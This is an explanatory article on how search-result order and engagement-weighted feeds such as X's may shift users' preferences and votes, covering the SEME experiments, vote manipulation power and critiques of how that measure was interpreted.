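# How search rankings and engagement-driven feeds can shift beliefs, interests and values

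## How search engines and feeds decide what people see

Far more web pages and posts exist than anyone could read, so search engines and social media feeds put them in an order, and people mostly read from the top. A search engine orders web pages in response to a query. A recommender system, the software behind a feed such as Facebook's or X's, needs no query. It selects and orders items for each user by predicting how that user will respond. Researchers have argued for more than a decade over whether this ordering also changes the people who see it.

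In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and his co-author Ronald Robertson claimed that search results ranked to favour one candidate can shift the opinions and votes of undecided people. They called this the search engine manipulation effect (SEME). Feeds raise a different concern. Many companies train their recommender systems to maximise engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and return visits. Critics argue that such a system can end up changing what its users like and value, because changed users may be easier to engage. This change would happen slowly over many visits and without anyone at the company having to intend it, whereas SEME concerns a slanted list and, usually, one decision.

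### Why position on a results page matters

A search engine keeps an index of web pages, scores the pages that match a query and lists the highest scorers first. In a 2015 paper, which Epstein reprinted in *America's Digital Shield* (2023), Epstein and Robertson cited an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine. The first result took 32.5% of the clicks, the second took 17.6%, and the whole first page took 91.5%. The last result on the first page drew 140% more clicks than the next result, which was at the top of the second page, so having to turn a page evidently puts people off. These figures describe the results page of the early 2010s, not today's.

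Click shares alone overstate the effect of position, because a good search engine puts the most useful page first and people would often choose that page wherever it appeared. Eye-tracking studies provide better evidence. In them, people focused on the highest results even when a lower one suited their search better. In Epstein and Robertson's laboratory experiments, some participants saw the same 30 results in the reverse order from others, and clicks still concentrated at the top. The pattern of clicks correlated at 0.90 with the one from the 300 million clicks.

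The reason people behave like this is less certain. Epstein attributes it to habit. Most searches are for a simple fact, such as the name of a state's governor, and the right answer appears first, so people learn to treat the top results as the best and truest. He reports an experiment in which he and his colleagues broke this habit by placing the answers to simple questions at random positions in the list, and politically slanted results then had less influence. But trust in the ranking is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because candidates listed first on a ballot also gain votes (15% in one experiment that the 2015 paper cites), even though people don't assume that ballots list candidates by merit.

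A search result's position could influence a reader in two ways, and the dispute over the search engine manipulation effect (SEME) is partly about which one is responsible. An order effect is influence from an item's place in the list, whatever else the person reads. An exposure effect comes from the balance of views among the items the person opens. Someone who opens three pages praising one candidate and none praising the other has read one-sided material, which would be equally true if a friend had sent the links.

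### From thousands of posts to one feed

X, formerly Twitter, gives outsiders an unusually detailed view of a recommender system in use. According to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* (2026), the company first published code for its feed in 2023, left it without updates, and published a new version in January 2026. A much larger release followed in August 2026. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that this release included the weight of each signal, but that X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

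X (2026) describes two stages in choosing posts for a feed, retrieval and ranking. Retrieval gathers a few thousand candidates, including recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A model finds the posts from unfollowed accounts by representing the user and every post as lists of numbers learned from past behaviour, then picking posts whose numbers match the user's.

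The ranking model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, copy its link, follow its author, mute it or report it, and how many seconds the user will spend on it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the August code, counts about sixty of these predictions. The model bases them on the user's history, which in the January version meant the last 128 posts the user had engaged with, according to Social Media Today.

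The system then has to turn dozens of predictions into a single number, and X describes the result as a weighted combination:

score = (weight of a like × predicted chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × predicted chance of a reply) + … and so on for every response.

The model learns the chances from data, but people at X set the weights. In the August code, a like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and copying the link 20. Pressing "not interested" has a weight of about −43 and a report −234. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* gives matching figures for likes, replies and reports. This is a useful check because *A Like Is Worth 0.5* is based on a reading of the code done with the help of an AI system. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it, so some users were wrong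 to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so their predicted chance needs a large weight to have any effect.

When X sorts posts, it multiplies the scores of those from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It also lowers the score of each additional post by the same author so that one person cannot fill the screen. It selects the 50 highest-scoring posts and shows about 35.

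Finally, the system logs what the user does. Recent actions inform the next set of predictions, so a feed can change within minutes. Over a longer period, engineers retrain the models on accumulated behaviour. Researchers who studied X wrote in Fast Company Middle East that platforms use these interactions to learn their users' tendencies. A feed therefore depends partly on behaviour that earlier versions of the feed helped to bring about.

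### How the worse post can win

This arithmetic can favour a post that the user would rate lower. For example, suppose a nurse opens her feed. Post A is a clear guide to mending a bicycle, from an account she follows. Post B is a stranger's claim that nurses are lazy. She would say afterwards that A was worth her time and B was not. The weights below come from the August 2026 code, but the probabilities are invented.

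| Response | Weight | Chance for A | Adds to A | Chance for B | Adds to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 10% | 0.500 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.5% | −0.216 |
| Score | | | 0.107 | | 0.294 |

Post B scores far higher, and it still ranks first after the discount for strangers lowers its score to 0.22. Nearly all of its score comes from the one-in-ten chance that the nurse will write an angry reply, which the formula counts the same as a friendly one.

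A small change in one prediction can also reverse the order. If the predicted chance that she presses "not interested" on post B rises from 0.5% to 0.9%, B's score falls to about 0.09 and the bicycle guide comes first. The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether annoyed people use the button or just argue.

X can also change the ranking by adjusting the weights. In the summer of 2026, it raised the weight of a reply from 5 to 20 for original posts where the viewer and the author follow each other. If the nurse and the bicycle enthusiast follow each other, post A scores 0.26 and ranks above the insult. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who said that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait and that the change had cut it by an order of magnitude. Bier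 was describing his own product, and Engadget's writer saw no such improvement.

Worked examples of feed ranking date quickly because platforms often adjust the weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* warned in 2023. In the code Twitter released that year, a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5, according to Social Media Today's list. Peter Mick, who follows X's releases with an AI system's help, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 late in the year, while the weight on a like rose to 0.708. In October, X's owner, Elon Musk, announced models that better predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will finish it. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* points out that an outrageous claim can hold attention just as well as a useful explanation.

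### Engagement as a stand-in for benefit

Companies count replies, clicks and minutes to estimate whether a person found the feed worthwhile, which nobody can log directly. Ziv Epstein, a researcher on feeds (not the Robert Epstein of SEME), gives the reason in a 2026 article from Stanford University, saying, "Engagement is easy to measure." Goal misalignment here means the gap between engagement, which is the measured target, and the benefit to the user that it stands for.

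It is reasonable to use engagement as a stand-in for what people want. What people choose to open reveals something about their preferences, and can be a more accurate guide than their survey answers. Many viewers, for example, would say they like documentaries but seldom watch them. Engagement systems also use negative weights to take users' disapproval into account. Some companies now also ask users what they want. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) describes Facebook's usual method as inferring interests from thousands of signals, including what people like, comment on and watch, and introduces tools that let people say in their own words what they want to see.

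Still, researchers who have looked for the gap have found one. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The engagement ranking showed more emotional posts hostile to an opposing group, which users said made them feel worse. Milli and colleagues noted that almost nobody had previously tested how well such rankings satisfy people's stated preferences.

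In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X on 19 personal values and collected their feeds through a browser extension. The fieldwork took place in September and October 2024, according to Mint's *Not impressed with a political post on X?* The accounts people chose to follow broadly fitted their values, but the posts the ranking promoted often went against them. Replies seemed to be a large part of the reason, because people often used them to quarrel, though they made up only 6.8% of interactions. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the weight given to replies caused the mismatch, and its data predate X's 2026 changes. Still, it proposes the same mechanism as in the example of the nurse's feed.

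*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) built feeds that rank posts by the values a user asks for and compared them with engagement-ranked feeds. The average Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means identical order, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed order. This shows that engagement is a poor guide to the values people ask for. The paper's conclusion that current rankings do not reflect the values users want goes somewhat too far, because a ranking by values leaves out topic, freshness and quality of writing, and even a feed designed entirely for users' benefit might not match it closely if it weighed those things.

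### Beliefs, attitudes, preferences, interests and values

Talk of feeds and search results "changing minds" runs together several things that researchers measure separately. Bus travel can supply an example of each.

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that the last number 12 bus leaves at ten. It can be right or wrong, and a passenger can check this one against a timetable. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable feeling towards something, such as a passenger's dislike of the bus company. A preference ranks one option above another, such as taking the bus to work over driving. An interest is a subject that someone follows for its own sake, such as old trams. A value is a broad standard that someone applies across many parts of life, for instance that a decent town looks after people who cannot drive. The value studies above rely on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's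 theory of basic human values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues explain that in this theory some values support each other and others conflict.

These five can change independently. The passenger may learn that the last bus leaves at eleven and still dislike the bus company, or she may come to hate the company and still ride because parking costs too much. A result about one of the five is therefore weak evidence about the others. For example, Epstein and Robertson measured people's attitudes by asking how much they liked and trusted two candidates, and their preferences by asking whom they would vote for, but neither question measured their values.

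Another difficulty is that feed logs record only behaviour, so they may not show whether a feed changed a user's interests or learned what they already were. Suppose a man's feed contains a few chess videos in January and is full of them by June, and he watches nearly all of them. His interest in chess may have grown because the feed kept offering it. That would be a preference shift, a change in what a user likes or wants. He may equally have loved chess since school, and the recommender took six months to detect this. His viewing record could look the same in both cases.

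## The case that search rankings can shift votes

An experiment can distinguish changing someone's views from learning more about what they already were. Researchers ask people what they think, randomly assign them different rankings, and then ask again. Epstein and Robertson did this in five experiments, published in 2015, with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Epstein's group has since applied the method to other elections, questions outside politics, and videos.

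### The same pages in a different order

For the first three experiments, Epstein and Robertson recruited people in the San Diego area, 102 for each, and asked them about the 2010 race between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott for prime minister of Australia. The researchers chose a foreign election so that participants would have no settled view of it. Participants rated their familiarity with the candidates at 1.4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10.

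Each participant read short biographies of Gillard and Abbott and rated both of them for overall impression, trust and liking. They marked on a scale from −5 to +5 how likely they were to vote for one or the other, and then had to pick one. They then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine called Kadoodle, which showed 30 real search results, six to a page, linked to real web pages. They could open any result and stop whenever they felt they knew enough. Afterwards they answered the same questions again.

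Everyone had access to the same 30 results, and only the order differed. Three independent observers had rated how far each page favoured either candidate. One group of participants saw the pages ranked from most pro-Gillard to most pro-Abbott, and another saw the reverse. A control group saw an order that favoured neither candidate. The participants and the assistants who supervised them did not know the hypothesis or who was in which group.

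Two of the San Diego experiments added masking, placing an opposing result near the top of a biased ranking to make the bias harder to see. The milder version swapped the results in positions 4 and 27, so five of the six results on the first page still favoured the same candidate. The stronger version swapped those in positions 3 and 28. Epstein and Robertson then repeated the stronger version online with a national sample of Americans, and finally ran an experiment during a live election in India.

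| Participants | Election | Masking | VMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 in San Diego | Australia 2010 | None | 48.4% |
| 102 in San Diego | Australia 2010 | Positions 4 and 27 swapped | 63.3% |
| 102 in San Diego | Australia 2010 | Positions 3 and 28 swapped | 36.7% |
| 2,100 across the US | Australia 2010 | Positions 3 and 28 swapped | 37.1% |
| 2,150 across India | India 2014 | Not stated | 10.6% |

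The last column gives vote manipulation power (VMP), the percentage rise in the number of people choosing the candidate their ranking favoured. If x people chose that candidate before the search and x′ after it, VMP = (x′ − x) / x. Epstein and Robertson consider it the figure that someone trying to manipulate an election would most want to know.

### What the vote counts show

The national US experiment gives the clearest evidence because it was large and had a control group. Each of its three groups had 700 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

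| Ranking favoured | Gillard before | Gillard after | Abbott before | Abbott after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillard | 317 | 489 | 383 | 211 |
| Abbott | 316 | 228 | 384 | 472 |
| Neither | 333 | 377 | 367 | 323 |

Before the search, 701 people chose the candidate whom their ranking was about to favour (317 in the Gillard group and 384 in the Abbott group). Afterwards, 961 did (489 and 472). The VMP is the increase of 260 as a percentage of the original 701, which is 37.1%. As a share of all 1,400 people who saw a biased ranking, the increase is 18.6%. Critics of VMP object, among other things, to using only the candidate's initial supporters as the base.

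The raw counts show a large shift, whichever percentage one prefers. The two groups with biased rankings began with almost equal support for Gillard, at 317 and 316 people. After they spent an average of about five minutes with the same 30 pages, 489 people in one group and 228 in the other supported her. Random assignment rules out initial differences between the groups as the explanation, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

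The control group helps to explain why the Gillard ranking seemed to work better than the Abbott ranking. Gillard gained 44 votes in that group even though the order favoured neither candidate, so the pages as a whole were probably somewhat more favourable to her. After adjusting for that gain, the ranking that favoured Gillard won her 128 votes and the one that favoured Abbott won him 132, so the order had nearly the same effect in both directions.

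Participants' other answers moved the same way. On the scale from −5 to +5, the two groups diverged by about three points, and each candidate's ratings for trust, liking and overall impression rose or fell with the ranking. Online samples tend to be younger and more liberal than the electorate, so Epstein and Robertson also weighted the results to match the American population. The VMP was then 36.7% by one method and 33.5% by another.

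The San Diego experiments are much weaker evidence. Their VMPs of 48.4%, 63.3% and 36.7% come from net gains of 15, 19 and 11 votes, so we can learn little about masking by comparing them. Epstein and Robertson acknowledged that such small samples from one city might have exaggerated the effect.

The same caution applies to a figure that recurs in Epstein's later papers, a shift of up to 80% in some demographic groups. It comes from moderate Republicans in the national American experiment, with a 95% confidence interval from 62.5% to 97.5%. Epstein and Robertson looked at many overlapping groups, which they called somewhat arbitrary, and dividing a sample in enough ways will produce a few extreme results by chance. It is more useful to compare people by how much they knew about the candidates. The VMP was 38.7% among those who knew little and 19.3% among those who knew more.

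### Undecided voters in a real campaign

Americans choosing between two Australian candidates they have barely heard of have little reason to resist a ranking. In a real campaign, voters know the candidates and are also influenced by advertisements, news and friends. Epstein and Robertson raised this problem and tested the effect of rankings during India's 2014 general election. They recruited 2,150 English-speaking people who were undecided and had not yet voted, and assigned them to rankings that favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. The participants rated their familiarity with the candidates between 7.7 and 8.5 out of 10.

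The number who chose the favoured candidate rose from 728 to 805, a net gain of 77 people, or 3.6% of the participants. The VMP was 10.6%, under a third of the American figure. This is still the most important result in the 2015 paper for anyone worried about real elections, because the participants could vote in the election, knew the candidates and were living through the campaign. They also spent less than five minutes on average with the mock search engine.

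Partway through the study, Epstein and Robertson made small changes to the rankings on the advice of a hired consultant who knew Indian politics. Vote manipulation power (VMP) was 9.5% before the changes and 12.3% after, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, so the increase could be due to chance.

Epstein and Robertson also calculated that, without the 56 participants who reacted against their ranking, VMP would rise from 10.6% to 19.8%. Among those who saw the revised rankings, a similar exclusion raises it from 12.3% to 24.5%. They reason that a search company with detailed profiles of its users could predict who would react badly and show those people an ordinary ranking. But they identified these participants from answers given after the search, whereas a company would have to identify them beforehand. Excluding people who moved the wrong way would increase the measured effect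 in almost any persuasion experiment, so the 10.6% is a better guide to what the rankings did.

### From shifted voters to a winning margin

Epstein and Robertson next asked how close an election would have to be for a biased ranking to decide it. Suppose a country has a million voters, evenly divided between two candidates. If 80% of them have internet access and 10% of those are undecided, a search engine can reach 80,000 undecided voters. About half of these, 40,000, will already lean towards the candidate the ranking favours. A VMP of 25% adds 10,000 people to that number. Because these people would otherwise have voted for the opponent, the favoured candidate finishes 20,000 votes ahead, which is 2% of the electorate.

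The general formula follows the same steps. Let T be the number of voters, i the share with internet access and u the share of those who are undecided. The number of votes that change sides is

n = T × i × u × ½ × VMP.

The favoured candidate ends with T/2 + n votes and the opponent with T/2 − n, a difference of 2n. Dividing by T gives the controllable margin, W, as a share of the electorate:

W = i × u × VMP.

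The factor of one half cancels out because each vote that switches sides changes the margin by two votes. In the example, W = 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.02, or 2%, so a candidate on course to lose by less than 2% could win. W does not depend on the size of the country. In a three-way race, W is between 75% and 100% of this value, depending on how the votes divide between the two losing candidates.

The Indian experiment found a VMP of 10.6%, less than half the 25% used in this example, and substituting it lowers W to about 0.85%. That would still have been more than enough to reverse the Australian election that the American participants read about, which had a margin of 0.24%. Epstein and Robertson estimated that nearly a quarter of national elections end with margins below 3%, so the argument requires close elections and a dominant search engine, but not enormous shifts.

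W is a maximum, however, reached only if every undecided voter with internet access sees a biased ranking and responds as the participants did, and the shift lasts until they vote. Epstein and Robertson accepted that the effect might be brief, since laboratory changes in attitude sometimes fade within hours, but argued that a real manipulation could expose people repeatedly for weeks.

They also gave reasons to worry more about a search engine than about a partisan newspaper or television channel. They cited an estimate by DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) that biased coverage by Fox News moved 10,757 votes in Florida in the 2000 presidential election, which George W. Bush won there by 537. A party that dislikes a channel's coverage can buy advertisements or appear on another channel, but it has no comparable way to counter a search ranking when one company handles most searches. *Can biased search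 results change people's opinions about anything at all* (Epstein and Li, 2024) puts the leading engine's share at about 92% of searches outside mainland China. Search companies can also tailor results to individuals, so a regulator might see a balanced page while an undecided voter sees a slanted one. The company usually keeps no public record of what each person saw.

The bias can also arise without anyone intending it. Search engines rank sites partly by popularity, so a candidate who gains support may rise in the results, and the higher ranking may then bring more support. Epstein and Robertson called this a digital bandwagon effect. They built a mathematical model of it, which they described as highly conjectural and impossible to verify at the time.

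Epstein and Robertson (2016) made the boldest version of the claim the following year, writing in an abstract about the British election that a single search company may already be determining the outcomes of upwards of 25% of elections. This goes well beyond the Kadoodle experiments, which measure how people respond to a slanted list and cannot show whether Google produces one. A quarter of elections may be close enough for a biased ranking to matter, but a search engine decides them only if its rankings are biased in favour of the candidate who would otherwise lose.

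### Other elections, topics and videos

The researchers found an effect similar to the national American result when they studied a different election. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) used the contest between David Cameron and Ed Miliband in the last days before Britain's general election of May 2015. Four raters scored web pages for bias, and the researchers kept the 15 that most favoured each man. Among the 1,200 people who searched without any warning about bias, VMP was 39.0% (confidence interval 34.2% to 43.9%), very close to the earlier 37.1%.

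In this experiment the control ranking alternated between pages for Cameron and pages for Miliband, and the shift disappeared. The same pages produced a large effect in one order and none in another, so the order must be responsible, at least for what people went on to read. The researchers also published their data and code so others can check the analysis. The experiment was not an independent replication, because Epstein and Robertson were two of the paper's four authors. Most participants were also not British voters, as about 86% of the sample across the paper's three experiments lived in the United States.

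Epstein and Li also tested whether rankings could shift opinions unrelated to candidates. They asked participants whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. They included only people who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic, and showed them a short paragraph for each side before the search. After the search, the number of people who chose the view the rankings favoured rose by 25.0% for artificial intelligence (from 124 to 155), by 30.9% for fracking (from 136 to 178) and by 17.8% for sexual orientation.

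The researchers ran the experiments on artificial intelligence and fracking in March 2016, eight years before publication. The delay matters most for artificial intelligence, because participants rated their familiarity with the arguments on each side at only 3.1 out of 10, and fewer people today would be so unfamiliar with them. The results still support the broader claim that a ranking can influence people who have yet to form a view, but they don't show whether it can influence people with firm convictions, whom the researchers excluded.

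A ranking against artificial intelligence also moved readers more than a ranking in favour of it, by 1.6 points on an 11-point scale compared with 0.37. The control group drifted slightly against artificial intelligence, but that accounts for only part of the difference. Warnings about the technology may have been more persuasive than praise for it, or harder to forget.

In *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, Epstein and Flores (2024) extended the method from search results to something closer to a feed, an imitation of YouTube with 40 videos about the 2019 Australian election. In sessions held in December 2021 and January 2022, participants watched for 10 to 15 minutes, and whenever a video ended, the next in the list played automatically unless they chose another. Placing one candidate's videos first produced a vote manipulation power (VMP) of 51.5% among 959 American voters. In a second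 experiment, with 491 people and an order that masked the bias, the VMP was 65.6%.

These shifts are larger than those from search results, and automatic play is a likely reason, since search users have to choose each page. In the unmasked experiment, nearly 57% of the videos that participants watched were the ones the system had lined up next. But the videos came in a fixed order regardless of what the viewer did, so the experiment doesn't test whether a recommender system trained on engagement would learn to push people in one direction.

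The order worked mainly by lowering participants' opinion of the favoured candidate's opponent. In the unmasked video experiment, the overall impression of the favoured candidate rose by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, while that of his opponent fell by 2.19. Participants had liked both men after reading their biographies, so the ratings had more room to fall than to rise.

### Repeated searches and familiar candidates

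Epstein and Robertson suggested that repetition would strengthen the effect, but for a decade nobody published a test of this on search results. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (Epstein, Newland and Tang, 2025) then reported an experiment in which undecided Americans searched for information about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. One group searched once. Another searched three times, and each time the ranking favoured the same candidate but included new pages. VMP was 11.5% in the first group. In the second, it was 14.3% after one search, 20.2% after two and 22.6% after three.

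The data come from people recruited on 9 and 10 May 2016, nine years before publication. The researchers did not preregister the study, which would have meant recording their methods and planned analyses before collecting data. Preregistration makes it harder to choose the best-looking analysis after seeing the results.

Repeated searches did appear to increase the shift, which was significantly larger after two and three searches than in the group that searched once. But the gains shrank quickly, from 14.3 percentage points with the first search to 5.9 with the second and 2.4 with the third. The third gain is smaller than the 2.8-point difference between the two groups after one search, which was due to chance because both had received the same treatment. The effect therefore seems to level off, although Epstein (2024) says in *The Ultimate Mind Control Machine* that repeated exposure increases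 shifts "predictably and additively". The searches were also close together, so the results don't show whether opinions remain changed weeks later.

The same paper includes an experiment from early 2024 on an imitation of X, where VMP rose from 49.7% to 69.1% over three rounds of posts. Each round of 14 posts contained two news alerts that criticised one of the candidates, and which candidate they named depended on the participant's group. The result is less relevant to rankings because it concerns repeated negative messages, which would probably persuade some readers wherever they appeared in the feed.

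The experiment with Trump and Clinton is more informative about the size of the effect, because Americans already knew both candidates well.

| Election and sample | Familiarity with the candidates, out of 10 | VMP after one search |
|---|---|---|
| Australia 2010, US online sample | 1.9 | 37.1% |
| UK 2015, mostly US sample | 5.2 for Cameron, 2.8 for Miliband | 39.0% |
| India 2014, Indian voters | 7.7 to 8.5 | 10.6% |
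| US 2016, US sample | About 8 for both | 11.5% and 14.3% |

VMP was between about 10% and 15% when participants knew the candidates well and close to 40% when they did not. Familiarity may not fully explain the difference, because the samples also differed in country, number of candidates and recruitment method. The pattern was also inconsistent within the British experiment, where participants more familiar with the candidates moved less when the ranking favoured Cameron but more when it favoured Miliband. Even so, the lower range is the more reasonable starting point for a national election between famous politicians. The higher figure may suit a local contest or a referendum on an obscure question, where voters could get most of their information from a search.

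### Why a ranking might be so persuasive

Epstein thinks that the habit of trusting top results, learned from everyday factual searches, also explains why search rankings influence people more than other lists do. Psychologists call this kind of learning, in which rewards make a behaviour more frequent, operant conditioning. Epstein and his colleagues Michael Lothringer and Vanessa Zankich point to a list of the 100 most common search terms, 86% of which were short queries for simple facts or particular websites.

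In their experiment on breaking the habit, 551 American voters first used the mock search engine to answer five factual questions. For one group, the correct answer was always in the top result. For the other, it could be anywhere except in the first two positions. Both groups then searched for information about political candidates with a biased ranking. Voting preferences shifted towards the favoured candidate by 34.6% in the group that had learned to trust the top result and by 17.1% in the other. *Why Is the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) So Large* (Epstein and Robertson, 2016), an earlier report of the hypothesis, gave 44.2% and 17.1%.

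Surprisingly, five questions halved an effect that had supposedly built up over years. The habit may be easy to interrupt. Or participants may have learned only that this particular search engine was unreliable, and stopped relying on it. In that case, the result would still show that trust in the ranking matters, but it would be weaker evidence that daily conditioning created the trust.

The choice of which participants to compare may also have affected the result. The researchers concentrated on the 355 people who had answered all five questions correctly, reasoning that the training had affected them most. A perfect score took more patience when the answers were buried in the results than when they were always at the top, and patient people may read further down any list of results. The smaller shift in the group with buried answers could therefore reflect the kind of people who remained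 in it as well as the training.

People who had just been trained not to expect the answer at the top still shifted by 17.1%, although this shift was not statistically significant in the 2016 report. If the remaining effect is real, it may come from the pages themselves, because a person who distrusts a ranking but opens its first few results will still read mostly one side.

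## The case that the search effect is real but overstated

Critics mostly accept that a slanted ranking can sway people who know little about a choice. They dispute how large the effect is and how it comes about, and they reject Epstein's claim that Google has used it to move millions of votes. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig gives the most detailed statistical critique in *Watching the watchers*, an article for the non-profit group AlgorithmWatch. She accepts that the order of results influenced participants in the 2015 experiments, but argues that the measure used, vote manipulation power (VMP), makes the effect look much larger than it was.

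### What a VMP of 37% means

VMP measures growth in a candidate's support, so it depends on how much support the candidate had at the start. If 10 people in 100 choose a candidate before a search and 15 do afterwards, VMP is 50%. If support goes from 50 to 55, the same gain of five people gives a VMP of 10%. Zweig prefers to divide the gain by the number of people in the group, or by the number who first chose someone else. The table applies all three measures to the two large experiments of 2015.

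| Ranking favoured | Group size | Supporters before and after | VMP | Gain as share of the group | Gain as share of those who first chose someone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillard (US sample) | 700 | 317 → 489 | 54.3% | 24.6% | 44.9% |
| Abbott (US sample) | 700 | 384 → 472 | 22.9% | 12.6% | 27.8% |
| Gandhi (India) | 709 | 115 → 144 | 25.2% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| Kejriwal (India) | 688 | 183 → 199 | 8.7% | 2.3% | 3.2% |
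| Modi (India) | 753 | 430 → 462 | 7.4% | 4.2% | 9.9% |

Overall, the net gain was 18.6% of participants in the American experiment and 3.6% in India, compared with VMPs of 37.1% and 10.6%. The Indian rows also show that VMP can be misleading when used to compare candidates. Gandhi and Modi gained almost the same share of their groups, but Gandhi's VMP is more than three times Modi's because he started with 115 supporters and Modi with 430.

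In their discussion section, Epstein and Robertson describe VMP as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. Zweig is right that this is a mistake. Their description would mean that 37 in every 100 Americans changed sides, when the net figure was about 19.

She is less convincing about why the number is so high. She objects that VMP adds the effects of favouring each candidate, although a real manipulator would favour only one. But VMP also adds the candidates' initial supporters, so it is a weighted average of the 54.3% for Gillard and the 22.9% for Abbott. VMP is twice the share of participants who changed sides because only half the participants initially supported the favoured candidate.

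With three candidates, each candidate's starting share is closer to a third, and the gap between VMP and the share of participants who switch is wider. Zweig gives an invented example with three groups of 600 people, each split evenly among the candidates. In each group, the ranking raises support for the candidate it favors from 200 to 420. Across the three groups, the favored candidates gain 660 supporters on a starting total of 600, so VMP is 110%, although only 37% of the 1,800 participants have switched candidates.

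Despite her objection, the formula for the controllable margin, W = i × u × VMP, still holds when two candidates start level among the undecided. Epstein and Robertson described VMP wrongly, but it is the right number to use in the formula. The American counts confirm this. Before the search, 701 of the 1,400 people chose the candidate their ranking would favour and 699 chose the other, a lead of 2. Afterwards the count was 961 to 439, a lead of 522. The lead grew by 520, twice the net gain of 260 supporters, and 520 is 37.1% of 1,400, the same percentage as VMP.

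The formula works less well for India, because it assumes that half of the undecided voters already lean towards the favoured candidate, but in India only about a third did. If 8% of the electorate is online and undecided, as in the earlier example, W for India is 0.85%, or as little as 0.64% after Epstein and Robertson's adjustment for three-way races. Counting the votes directly gives a W of about 0.5%, because the favoured candidate's margin against the strongest rival improved by an average of 6.2 percentage points among participants. That is small, but still twice the margin that decided the Australian election of 2010.

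Zweig summarizes the Indian result as showing that a ranking could shift 2% to 4% of all voters, which is probably too high. She doubts that the Indian participants were really undecided, since they knew the candidates well. But Epstein and Robertson recruited people who said they were undecided, so the percentage applies to undecided voters, not the whole electorate. If one voter in ten is undecided, a 3.6% shift among them is 0.36% of the electorate.

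### How 10.6% became "20% or more"

The abstract of the 2015 paper states that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more". Every VMP from the American samples exceeds 20%. The Indian figure, the only one from people who could vote in the election, comes close to 20% only when Epstein and Robertson exclude the 56 participants who abandoned the candidate favoured by the rankings.

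The favoured candidates in India began with 728 supporters, gained 133 and lost 56, a net increase of (133 − 56) / 728, or 10.6%. Leaving out the 56 people also removes them from the starting total, so the increase becomes 133 / 672, or 19.8%. Some people give different answers to the same question ten minutes apart whatever they read in between, and they drift in both directions. If only those who drifted away from the favoured candidate are removed, those who drifted toward the candidate are still counted as if the ranking had persuaded them.

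The often-repeated figure of 80% comes from moderate Republicans in Epstein and Robertson's American experiment, though Zweig mistakenly traces it to India as well. The highest figure they reported for an Indian group was 72.7%, for unemployed men from Kerala, with a confidence interval from 46.4% to 99.0%. Her statistical objection, that searching through many subgroups will produce extreme results by chance, applies to both countries. The Indian subgroups also included conservative women, whose VMP was −11.8%. Taken at face value, this would mean that rankings favoring a candidate reduced these women's support for that candidate.

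The mistaken reading of VMP makes the 80% figure more misleading. Zweig quotes Epstein as saying that rankings can shift "as many as 80% of voters" in some groups, but in an evenly split group, a VMP of 80% means that 40 people in 100 changed sides.

### What the election experiments leave out

The Indian experiment had no neutral group, so nobody knows how participants would have voted after reading a balanced list. Random assignment still allows a comparison between the three slanted rankings. Modi gained 32 votes in the group whose ranking favoured him and lost 17 in each of the other two. A favourable ranking raised support for each candidate by about 5 to 7 percentage points compared with a ranking that favoured a rival. The effect in India was therefore real, but it would probably have looked smaller in comparison with a neutral ranking.

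Zweig also finds it unsurprising that information of any kind influences people who are choosing between two foreign politicians they neither know nor care about. Results from Epstein's own group fit this objection. In the experiments by Epstein and Li, VMP was lowest for sexual orientation, where participants rated their familiarity with the arguments at 7.3 out of 10, more than twice their rating for artificial intelligence. The mock search engine was also unrealistic, since Zweig could not think of a query that would return one list of pages about two or more rival candidates. A voter who types in a politician's name will mostly get pages about that politician, and may need a second search to find the case for the opponent.

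None of the experiments recorded an actual vote. In 2020, the statistician Aaron Brown examined Epstein's research for Reason's *Does Google Secretly Manipulate Us To Vote for Democrats?* and found no obvious flaw in the experiments. He objected to Epstein applying their results to elections, where family, religion, advertisements and much else also influence people. Brown pointed out that participants in such studies often give the answer they think the researcher wants, and that the people easiest to move in five minutes are probably the least likely to vote. Epstein replied that stated intentions predict votes very well. That reply is more persuasive for a poll taken just before an election than for a question about a candidate someone first read about a few minutes earlier.

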